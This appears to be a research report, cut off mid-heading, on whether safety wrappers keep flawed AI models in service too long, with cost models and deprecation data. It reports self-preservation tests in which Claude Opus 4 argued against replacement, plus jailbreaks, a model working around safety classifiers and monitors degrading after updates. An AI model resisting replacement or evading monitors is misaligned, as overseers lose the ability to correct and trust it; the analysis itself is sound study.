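# Do safety wrappers keep poorly understood AI models in service too long?

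## What is a safety wrapper, and when has a model been in service too long?

A safety wrapper is any safeguard that a developer adds around an AI model without changing the model itself, such as a filter that blocks questions about making weapons or a standing instruction to be careful with medical advice. When a model already in use turns out to have a fault, its developer can try to train the fault out, withdraw the model, or wrap it. Wrapping is usually the quickest option. But a wrapper that works tolerably well might remove the reason to retrain or withdraw the model, so that a flawed and poorly understood model stays in service too long. No study has tested this directly.

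### Why nobody can edit a model like a program

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. The weights are not written by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts all of them until the predictions fit an enormous collection of text, and further training pushes the model towards answers that people or other models have rated well. The finished weights are the underlying model, and everything else between them and the user is engineered separately.

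When ordinary software computes a tax wrongly, a programmer finds the faulty line, changes it, and can often show that nothing else changed. A language model that gives overconfident advice on drug doses has no single line to fix. The tendency is spread across a great many weights, most of which also contribute to other abilities, such as arithmetic and French grammar. Researchers can sometimes alter one narrow behaviour by changing weights directly, but then they have to check everything else again.

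The usual remedy is more training, but a model trained heavily on one thing can get worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gave forgetting and cost as reasons why retraining was often a poor defence against new attacks, and described a shift towards filtering models' inputs and outputs. The cost argument is weaker now, since Anthropic, one of the largest developers, released three successive versions of its most capable public model between June and November 2026.

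### The kinds of wrapper

The usual industry term is "guardrail", which authors define differently. The narrowest definition is in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), where a model $M$ turns a prompt $x$ into an output $y$, a guardrail $G$ acts on that output, and the user receives $y' = G(y)$. A policy function gives each output a 1 or a 0, and the guardrail suppresses the zeros. This definition leaves out anything that happens before the model answers. Dong and colleagues include checks on the input as well, and the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) also counts instructions to the model. In this report, "safety wrapper" covers all of these and limits on who may use the model, but excludes anything that changes the model's weights. A light round of extra training therefore counts as retraining, even if the developer announces it as a safeguard.

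A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on its model Claude Fable 5.1, shows how much one can reduce harmful responses. Testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of its responses did not help with the harm. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, which uses a system prompt, the share was 99.53%, so failures fell from about 53 in a thousand to about 5. The previous version, Fable 5, scored 96.94% without a prompt and 99.54% on the site. On this test, the newer model did somewhat worse than the older one without a prompt, but the two did almost equally well with it.

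Classifiers are separate models that label inputs or outputs so that the developer can block some of them. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training a rival on its answers. They worked with a router, which sends some messages to a different model from the one the user chose. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

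Developers can retune these parts within weeks. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier on July 1, 2026, after a temporary withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) that had prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests.

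A monitor watches a model's use or behaviour and raises alarms, and it may also block what it flags. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use found rare cases of the 5.1 model working around safety classifiers. An access limit restricts who can use the model. Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, was at first available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

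All of these can fail, and for some policies errors are mathematically unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that an error-free guard, one that blocks all forbidden text and nothing else, is possible exactly when an algorithm can tell whether any given output violates the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a real guard errs, and errors might be very rare.

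The more ordinary failure is a harmful answer that looks normal. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski give the examples of plausible but inaccurate medical guidance and discrimination that uses no banned word. They have fairly crude filters in mind, so their criticism applies less to Anthropic's classifiers, which are themselves AI systems. But someone still has to decide in advance what those classifiers should catch.

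### One model, two products

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The two products have the same price.

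Accounts differ on how heavily Mythos is safeguarded. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that it does not have those safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, called its safeguards more permissive. Mowshowitz's description better matches the previous version, for which Anthropic said it had relaxed certain safeguards for vetted customers.

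Any fault in the shared weights is present in both products, however the wrappers handle it. Anthropic relied on this in June, when it tested Mythos 5 for deception and similar behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would get similar results. Withdrawing one product therefore doesn't retire the model. If Fable 5.2 went off sale, the same weights would still be used to serve Mythos customers.

The split is a poor example of a neglected repair, though. Fable's extra safeguards restrict skills that are useful to defenders and researchers but dangerous when attackers use them. Anthropic would not want to train those skills away, since it sells them to Mythos customers.

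### What a developer can do instead

Retraining means changing the weights to correct a fault, either by further training or by training from scratch. The result is a different model, with its own faults still to be found. Developers often sell each version as a snapshot, a fixed, dated version that customers can request by name, so the old weights may stay on sale beside the new ones. Replacement means the developer recommends a successor and customers switch to it. Partial withdrawal ends service for some users or some uses. It can use the same controls as an access limit, but people lose access they already had. Retirement means the developer stops using the model to answer requests.

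Retirement normally begins with deprecation, an announcement that a model will be shut down, made while customers can still use it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the steps for the models it sells to software developers. On June 11, 2026 it deprecated the snapshot of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025, named GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor, and set the shutdown for December 11. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may also be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, in which case the model is only partially withdrawn.

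### Three ways of not understanding a model

"Poorly understood" can mean that nobody knows the cause of a known fault. The system card for Mythos 5.2, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology work, such as citing superficially relevant literature or overrating the novelty of a minor variation. The card adds that previous models did the same, so successive rounds of training have not removed the fault. Retraining without knowing the cause is something of a gamble. Developers can build a wrapper without knowing the cause, as long as they have some way to recognise the bad output.

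It can also mean that the range of faults is unknown. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses) without producing a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic itself thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. The wrapper's range of faults is therefore unknown too, and a long search that finds nothing is less reassuring than it sounds.

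It can also mean that tests do not predict behaviour in use. The workarounds that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught, together with some related misbehaviour, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a laboratory test with 1,000 independent trials would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$), while a service that handles millions of requests would produce it daily. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It also found the model unusually able to control what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

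A developer can be ignorant in one of these ways but not the others. For example, it might know that a model flatters people because raters rewarded flattery during training, but not know all the situations in which the flattery does damage.

### When service has lasted too long

A model has been in service too long once an available alternative would have done less harm for the same benefit, with transition costs included. Actual service lives vary a good deal, and age alone doesn't determine whether a model is overdue for replacement. A three-month-old model might be overdue, while an old one with no better substitute is not.

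The alternative has to be available, so a safer model that the developer could have built but did not have ready does not count. Whether the developer should have started building it sooner is a fair but separate question. The alternative also has to provide the same benefit, since otherwise switching every model off would always count as the better option. If a model does more harm than good, withdrawing it is justified even without a substitute. The old model has to be judged with its wrapper on, because that is what people use.

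The disruption from replacing a model is easy to underestimate. Software that worked with the old model can break, and people lose particular behaviour they relied on. OpenAI tells its customers to run representative requests through both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch, and it gives them notice so they have time to do this.

Write $h_{old}$ and $h_{new}$ for the harm per month from the wrapped old model and from its alternative, $C$ for the one-off cost of moving, and $n$ for the number of months before something else would replace both. Moving now is better when

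$$(h_{old} - h_{new}) \times n > C.$$

In an invented example, the old model causes 40 units of harm a month, an alternative would cause 25, and switching does the equivalent of 90 units of harm once. The monthly reduction offsets the harm of switching after six months. If the alternative will serve for a year, each month of delay adds 15 units of avoidable harm. If a much better model is due in four months, waiting is right, even though the old model is more harmful than the alternative.

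Nobody can observe the harm both models would do in the same service. While the old model is in use, its harm is at least partly on record, but the harm the alternative would have done with the same users and requests is a counterfactual. After the switch, the old model's harm becomes the counterfactual. Running both models on the same requests helps, as does moving a random portion of users first, but neither method captures harm that takes months to appear, or users who change their habits to suit the new model. If tests predict behaviour badly, they do so for the successor too. A model may therefore turn out to have been overdue for replacement at a time when a careful developer could not have known it.

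The best date to switch can also differ between the developer and everyone together. Visible harm reaches the developer as complaints, bad press, lawsuits or cost. Hidden harm is never traced to the model, or word of it never reaches the developer. Suppose switching saves 15 units a month, of which only 3 would ever have been visible, and the developer bears 30 of the 90 units of moving cost while customers bear the rest. The developer then breaks even after ten months, while everyone together breaks even after six. If the next model is eight months away, the switch is worth making overall, but the developer has no selfish reason to make it. A wrapper can widen that gap if it removes mainly visible harm.

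A developer that counts only its own costs may also retire a model that people would have been better off keeping for a while. The developer pays for the servers and staff that keep an old model available, while customers do most of the work of migrating to a new one.

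## How could a wrapper delay the retirement of a model?

A wrapper reduces harm, which also reduces the benefit of replacing the model inside it. That can be a good reason to keep the model, but it becomes a problem when the wrapper mostly stops the harm people notice and leaves other harm in place.

### Keep or replace?

The earlier test for an overdue model left out running costs. A wrapper takes computing power and staff time, and it costs users something whenever it blocks a harmless request. Write $h$ for harm per month, $k$ for running cost per month, $n$ for the months of service that remain and $C$ for the one-off cost of replacement, all in the same units. Replacing now is better when

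$$\big[(h_{old} + k_{old}) - (h_{new} + k_{new})\big] \times n > C.$$

In this invented example, sixteen months of service remain, the old model and its replacement cost the same to run, and switching costs 240 units. Harm next year counts as much as harm today. Without a wrapper, the old model does 100 units of harm a month, 60 visible to the developer and 40 hidden. The wrapper stops 80% of the visible harm but only 20% of the hidden harm.

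| Option | Visible harm per month | Hidden harm per month | Total over 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model bare | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Keep the old model wrapped | 12 | 32 | 704 |
| Replace at once | 12 | 8 | 560, including the 240 for replacement |

Replacing the model at once is best overall. But a developer that counts only visible harm sees 12 units a month whether or not it replaces the model, so spending 240 units on replacement seems to bring no benefit. Without the wrapper, replacement would reduce visible harm by 48 units a month, or 768 over the whole period, and the same developer would replace the model. Here, the wrapper leaves everyone together 144 units worse off.

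The wrapper rightly weakens the case for replacement, even for a developer that takes everything into account. Replacing the bare model breaks even after three months, while replacing the wrapped one takes ten. If only eight months of service remained, the developer should keep the wrapped model.

A wrapper is easier to justify if the successor isn't ready. Suppose the successor needs four months of preparation. Over 16 months, wrapping the old model and then replacing it leads to 656 units of harm. Keeping it wrapped throughout leads to 704, and leaving it unwrapped until the successor arrives leads to 880. So over that period, even a wrapper that prevents replacement altogether results in less harm than no wrapper. This is no longer true if service lasts 24 months or more, because the hidden harm keeps adding up.

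All of this depends heavily on the assumption that the wrapper stops 20% of the hidden harm. If it stopped more than 42.5%, keeping the wrapped model for all 16 months would be better than replacing it at once. Hidden harm is hard to measure, so a real developer might not know whether its wrapper stopped more or less than that.

### Less visible harm, less pressure

A wrapper would plausibly stop more visible harm than hidden harm, because developers write filters against failures they have heard about. *LiSA* (2026), which proposes a guardrail that learns during use, describes collecting more examples and updating the guardrail as a natural response to new failures. In the settings it considers, feedback arrives as occasional user reports. A guardrail that improves only through such reports will not get better at stopping harm that nobody reports.

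Whether people then relax is a separate question, and economists have argued about a version of it for fifty years. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel protected drive more recklessly, an effect now called risk compensation. Peltzman studied the first US car safety regulations, from 1966, which required seat belts and other safety devices in all vehicles. According to Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the analysis found that the rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, and that the number of drivers killed did not change.

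Most of the later work found a smaller effect or none. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the devices' engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used records of belt use from every US jurisdiction. They found no significant support for compensation, and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the US road safety agency had estimated.

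*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced that result and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. The main estimates show no rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, though a rise would be expected if belted drivers had become more reckless. Some estimates weighted by state population do show a rise in states that moved from a weaker law to a stronger one.

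The best evidence for Peltzman's view is *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), which followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. It found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the three economists inferred that drivers had traded safety for quicker trips. But they had no data on speed, and their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by 20%, an effect that such a small sample could easily miss, so I wouldn't rely on this result.

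Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says the remaining dispute is about the size of the effect in particular cases. The road studies therefore suggest that complete compensation is unlikely but partial compensation is possible. The comparison with AI is also loose. Reckless drivers risk injuring themselves, which limits how reckless they get, whereas a developer suffers none of the hidden harm. On the other hand, replacing a model is a rare and deliberate decision, and colleagues can object to it in a way that nobody objects to a driver's speed.

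The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates an extreme version of this worry with a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. The argument works only if failure is inevitable and gets worse the later it happens. A model with fixed weights does not become more powerful over time, although more people may come to rely on it. Unlike the climber, a wrapped model can also be retired before it fails.

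### Fewer incidents to learn from

A wrapper can also keep the people who could repair a fault from learning about it. The clearest evidence for this comes from hospitals. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems such as missing medication or broken equipment, and the rest were errors.

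For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which solved the problem for that evening but left the other unit short and didn't alert anyone to the supply failure. Only 7% of responses drew attention to the underlying problem, even though a single phone call to the right person would have counted.

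Most of the nurses interviewed felt gratified when they got round an obstacle, and 70% believed their manager expected them to cope alone, so laziness does not explain their behaviour. Tucker and Edmondson chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, so the sample is not representative, but there is little reason to think that ordinary hospitals do better.

How far this applies to AI depends on who builds the wrapper. When Anthropic adds a classifier to its own model, the company that could retrain the model already knows about the fault. Business customers are in a position closer to that of the nurses. According to *Enmo Safety* (2026), most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it, so they choose one from a catalogue, add a system prompt and some connecting code, and ship it. If a hundred such teams each write an instruction to work around the same fault, the developer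 may hear from none of them.

Patching can also use up the time that a repair would need. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. When a factory falls behind, its managers can skip maintenance and run the machines for longer. Output rises at once, but the machines later deteriorate and the factory falls behind again, so the managers skip more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

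Managers rarely notice the trap, because a shortcut helps immediately and does its damage months later, with no obvious link between the two. Firms also promote the people who rescue failing projects. The article's title comes from a car company engineer's complaint about this.

Firms can get out, although things usually get worse first. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. At a BP refinery in Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months of a similar programme, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

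An AI developer with a small team could have the same problem if the engineers who retune the filters would otherwise be looking for the cause of the fault. The comparison applies less well to the largest developers, because weights do not wear out like pumps and these companies train new models for commercial reasons whether or not the old ones are causing problems.

### Safeguards fitted to one model

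A wrapper can raise the cost of switching, $C$, if it works properly only with the model it was built for. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described an early form of this problem, which they called a correction cascade. Suppose a model $m_a$ solves problem $A$, and someone needs to solve a slightly different problem, $A'$. The quick way is to train a small second model, $m'_a$, that corrects the output of $m_a$. Other teams may then add models that correct the output of $m'_a$.

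Each correction depends on the errors of the model beneath it. Suppose $m_a$ predicts delivery times that are ten minutes too long for one city, and $m'_a$ subtracts ten minutes. If someone repairs $m_a$, the final predictions for that city will be ten minutes too short. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because improving any one part makes the whole system worse. They suggest either training the original model to handle both problems or building a separate model for $A'$. They wrote from experience and did not measure how common such deadlocks are. The surveys of software managers discussed later are closer to a measurement.

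A system prompt can create the same dependence. An instruction that makes an overcautious model bolder might make a well-balanced successor reckless. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that this dependence makes it harder to choose a replacement, since a candidate may do badly only because the prompt suits the old model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio's first move to a new model took a couple of months, and that a structured method cut this to a couple of weeks. Those figures cover all of an application's prompts, not just its safety instructions.

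Monitors that read a model's internal activity depend even more closely on that model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors on two small open models, then altered the models without changing the monitors. The study measured how reliably each monitor scored examples it should flag above examples it should not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Compressing the models lowered this measure by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases, while light further training did so in 43 to 54%.

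A monitor can raise more false alarms after a model update even if it still ranks examples well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models being monitored. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A developer that saw this increase might well blame the new model.

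Both problems were easy to fix. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 degraded monitors by realigning the new internal activity with the old, which took no new labelled examples. Shire and Kim returned the false-alarm rate to its target by resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts. But the model updates were mostly modest, and a successor with a different internal structure might need new monitors. In the worked example, replacement remains worthwhile unless refitting the safeguards costs more than 144 units.

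Customers do put off switching models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that about 80% of real moves away from a retired model came after the model was shut down. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice. The delay could reflect the work of refitting prompts and safeguards, but inattention would produce the same pattern. Users can also be attached to a model for its own sake, as some were to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

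### The wrapper as an argument for staying

Developers also use safeguards to justify keeping a model in service. They can do this formally with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets one out for an AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold, because the safeguards keep the risk below it as long as they remain in place. The safety case also commits the developer to correcting the deployment within one month of finding that the risk is too high.

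That commitment is worth having, but it requires the developer to compare the wrapped model only with a threshold, never with a successor. Suppose the threshold in the worked example were 50 units of harm a month. The bare model would cause 100 and fail. The wrapped model would cause 44 and keep passing every month, even though the successor would cause only 20. A developer could therefore follow this safety case faithfully and still keep the model too long.

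Real developers reason in a similar way when they release models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several of them added filters to new models in 2025 to block questions about weapons development. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous enough to need it. Adding a filter is sensible under that uncertainty. But these decisions were about releasing a model, and they leave open whether having a filter is enough reason to keep the model in service a year later, when a better alternative is available.

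*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that any particular judgement was wrong. The conflict matters more when the developer is deciding whether to keep a model than when it is launching one, because outside testers and reporters look at launches but not at decisions to leave a model running for another quarter.

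### How wrappers can speed up retirement

A monitor can reveal hidden harm. Suppose the developer in the worked example that counts only the harm it can see also pays the whole cost of replacement. It would replace the old model if a monitor revealed more than 62.5% of the hidden harm from both models. A monitor that revealed less would still provide useful information but would not change the developer's decision.

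Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare workarounds, which shows that monitors can find them. Similarly, Tucker and Edmondson observed in their hospital study that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were physically present on the unit. A monitor may also find very little harm, which would give the developer a legitimate reason to keep the model.

How much a wrapper delays a model's retirement depends largely on where it acts and whether it keeps records. A filter on outputs can log every bad answer it blocks, which gives the developer a count of the model's failures without anyone being harmed by them. A filter on inputs stops the request before the model answers, so nobody learns what the answer would have been. A developer that relies on input filters could find out by privately running a sample of the blocked requests through the model.

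Wrappers also cost money and reduce goodwill, which raises $k_{old}$. Their effect on usefulness varies a lot. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that a server-side safeguard for unsafe text made responses 22.3% less useful. Guardrails on AI agents' actions raised safety from 89.4% to 92.9% with no measurable loss in the number of tasks completed. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proved that, for some policies, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block some harmless outputs.

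In the worked example, the developer that ignores hidden harm would replace the old model if its wrapper cost at least 15 units a month more to run than the successor's. But successors usually come with wrappers of their own, so the difference may be small. Someone other than the developer may also bear the cost. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that nurses spent 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift on workarounds, time worth at least $256,000 a year in a 200-bed hospital. The hospitals tolerated this partly because nurses made up the time by skipping breaks and staying late without pay.

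When users complain about wrongful refusals, the developer can also loosen the wrapper, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks. This is easier than replacing the model, so I expect wrongful refusals to lead developers to change wrappers more often than to retire models.

Finally, many wrappers are not fitted to one particular model. Duan notes that guardrails that read only the text of prompts and answers are easier to reuse than monitors of internal activity. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes using smaller third-party models for moderation, which requires no change to the main model. Researchers are also trying to make internal monitors portable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a model's internal activity by how it relates to a set of reference prompts, so the monitor does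 not depend on the raw values inside one model.

A portable wrapper makes it easier to replace a model, since the successor can use the same wrapper with little extra work. But the developer can also launch a successor that has the old model's fault and rely on the wrapper to catch it. The fault would then remain in use even though the old model retired on time.

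## How long do AI models stay in service, and why are they withdrawn?

Large developers usually withdraw a model within two years of releasing it. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used four developers' published retirement schedules to calculate how long 141 dated snapshots of text models stayed in service. The median was 16 months overall, 18 for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for the French company Mistral and 10 for Google.

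Many of these snapshots were still in service in November 2026, so nobody knows their final age. Leaving them out would make service lives look too short, and so would treating their current age as final. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. At each age it considers only the snapshots that were still in service just before that age, works out what fraction of them survived it, and multiplies the fractions together:

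$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of snapshots in service just before age $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that retire at that age. Suppose ten snapshots reach 12 months and two of them retire then, which leaves 80%. Three of the other eight are too new to have reached 15 months, so they drop out of the count. If one of the remaining five retires at 15 months, the estimated share still in service after that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The median service life is the age at which this share falls to half.

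Google's figure is probably a little low because the Google page that Zhang and colleagues used no longer lists models retired before November 2025, including the Gemini 1.5 family. Google's cloud documentation does list them, and each Gemini 1.5 snapshot lasted exactly 12 months.

How long individual models stay in service varies widely around the median. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 and of o1, an early reasoning model, on October 23, 2026. One of these, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, had been available for 40 months. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

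A model's retirement date also depends on who sells it. As of June 2026, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, planned to retire GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026. OpenAI will serve the same snapshot until January 14, 2027. Microsoft also planned to let customers who had trained GPT-4.1 further keep using their versions until October 2027, 30 months after the model's release.

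### Most customers leave early

A model can lose most of its customers long before its developer switches it off. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to nearly all the major models. The data cover February 2024 to October 2026 and come mostly from archived copies of the site.

Developers gave final notice of retirement a median of 11 months after release. By then, a model version's share of the marketplace's revenue had fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and the version had earned 88% of the revenue it would ever earn there. At shutdown, its share was about 1% of its peak. Newer models from rival companies took most of the lost share.

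A model with a small market share could still get a lot of use, because the market was growing so fast. Zhang and colleagues looked at frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability when they launched. Among those still on sale after a year, the median version's share had fallen by more than 90%, but its revenue was only 8% lower than shortly after launch, because the marketplace had grown about twelvefold. The marketplace grew faster than the industry as a whole, and measured against the total revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the fall would be 67 to 78%. Harm depends on how much people use a model rather than on its market share, so an old model could still be doing much of the harm it did soon after launch.

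How quickly customers leave a model depends on what they use it for. In programming, which makes up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share halves in about nine weeks. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in health about nine months. In translation the share does not fall during the first year. Zhang and colleagues caution that customers keep adopting a version for translation through most of that year, which hides the departures. This also affects the figures for role-play and health, but less.

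They attribute most of the variation to how much each use benefits from a more capable model. The resulting order is unfortunate for safety. Programmers, who often find out quickly when code doesn't work, move to new models soonest, while health applications keep old models for longer, even though their users may not recognise a bad answer.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they can switch models by changing one line of text and many use the site for that reason. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and consumer products such as ChatGPT, which usually change their default model as soon as a new one comes out. The 16-month median doesn't depend on this sample of customers, because it comes from the developers' own schedules.

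### The reasons developers give

The written policies of the four companies differ mainly in how much warning customers get.

| Company | Minimum notice for a standard model | How the company sets the date | Provision for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Announces it for each model | Shorter notice for safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Promises about a year of service, then announces a date | None stated |
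| Google | None stated | Announces it once the next stable version is out | None stated |
| Microsoft | 60 days | Sets it at launch, 18 months ahead | Emergency retirement for compliance or security issues |

Companies usually retire models because of cost and the arrival of newer ones. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. In 2026, OpenAI told its customers about a long list of shutdowns in an email reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. It said the aims were "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". Several customers thought this was a poor reason to lose models they had spent a long time adapting.

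OpenAI and Anthropic both say they retire old models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. Safety therefore plays some part in retirements in general, but neither company names a fault that would be serious enough to end a model's service.

Microsoft comes closest to treating a fault as a reason to retire a model, since it reserves the right to withdraw one at short notice over compliance or security issues. OpenAI's exception covers how much notice it gives, though it implies that a safety concern could lead to a shutdown. Neither company says how serious the problem must be, or whether it would keep the model in service if a wrapper contained the problem.

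It can also be hard to tell whether a company has used its exception. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice, half its usual minimum, that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI gave no reason in its schedule, so customers can't tell whether it had a safety or compliance concern or had put these models in a different category.

OpenAI offers dedicated capacity for models it has shut down, and the policy does not exclude models that the company withdrew over a safety concern. OpenAI could still refuse a request, but it has not published a rule for when it would.

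The schedules also leave out temporary withdrawals. Anthropic's list shows Claude Fable 5 as active and has no entry for its June 2026 withdrawal, which followed the jailbreak described earlier. So at least one recent model left service over a safety weakness, and it returned with an extra wrapper.

Developers sometimes postpone retirement too. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that the company moved one image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027. OpenAI had planned to withdraw a March 2025 speech model on July 23, 2026, but now plans to keep it until January 6, 2027. A customer in the forum thread had objected to the original plan, saying that the newer snapshot was "still broken". OpenAI has not explained the change, but the complaint illustrates how a newer model can be worse for a particular job.

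### Anthropic's case for caution about retirement

Retiring a model can carry safety risks of its own. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) cites tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Claude Opus 4, the clearest example, argued in fictional scenarios to be kept in operation, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors".

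Anthropic has responded partly by training models to react better and partly by making retirement less final. It has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences about how Anthropic should develop and use later models, but it does not promise to act on them.

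In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. Its answers included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. The company also says that models might have interests that matter morally, and calls this the most speculative of its reasons.

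This is a better argument for retiring models carefully than for keeping them. The evidence comes from invented scenarios, and a model that might sabotage its replacement is worrying to leave in service. Preserving the weights could make retirement easier, since a developer that withdraws a model by mistake can bring it back. The company's researchers can also keep studying a fault after the public loses access to the model.

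Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but all paying users of claude.ai can still use it and software developers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose to keep this model available because users and researchers were fond of it, and considered it its best aligned model when it came out. The case shows that a model can remain in use after its scheduled retirement date, though Anthropic was not keeping a model it knew to be bad.

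### Customers who stay until the shutdown

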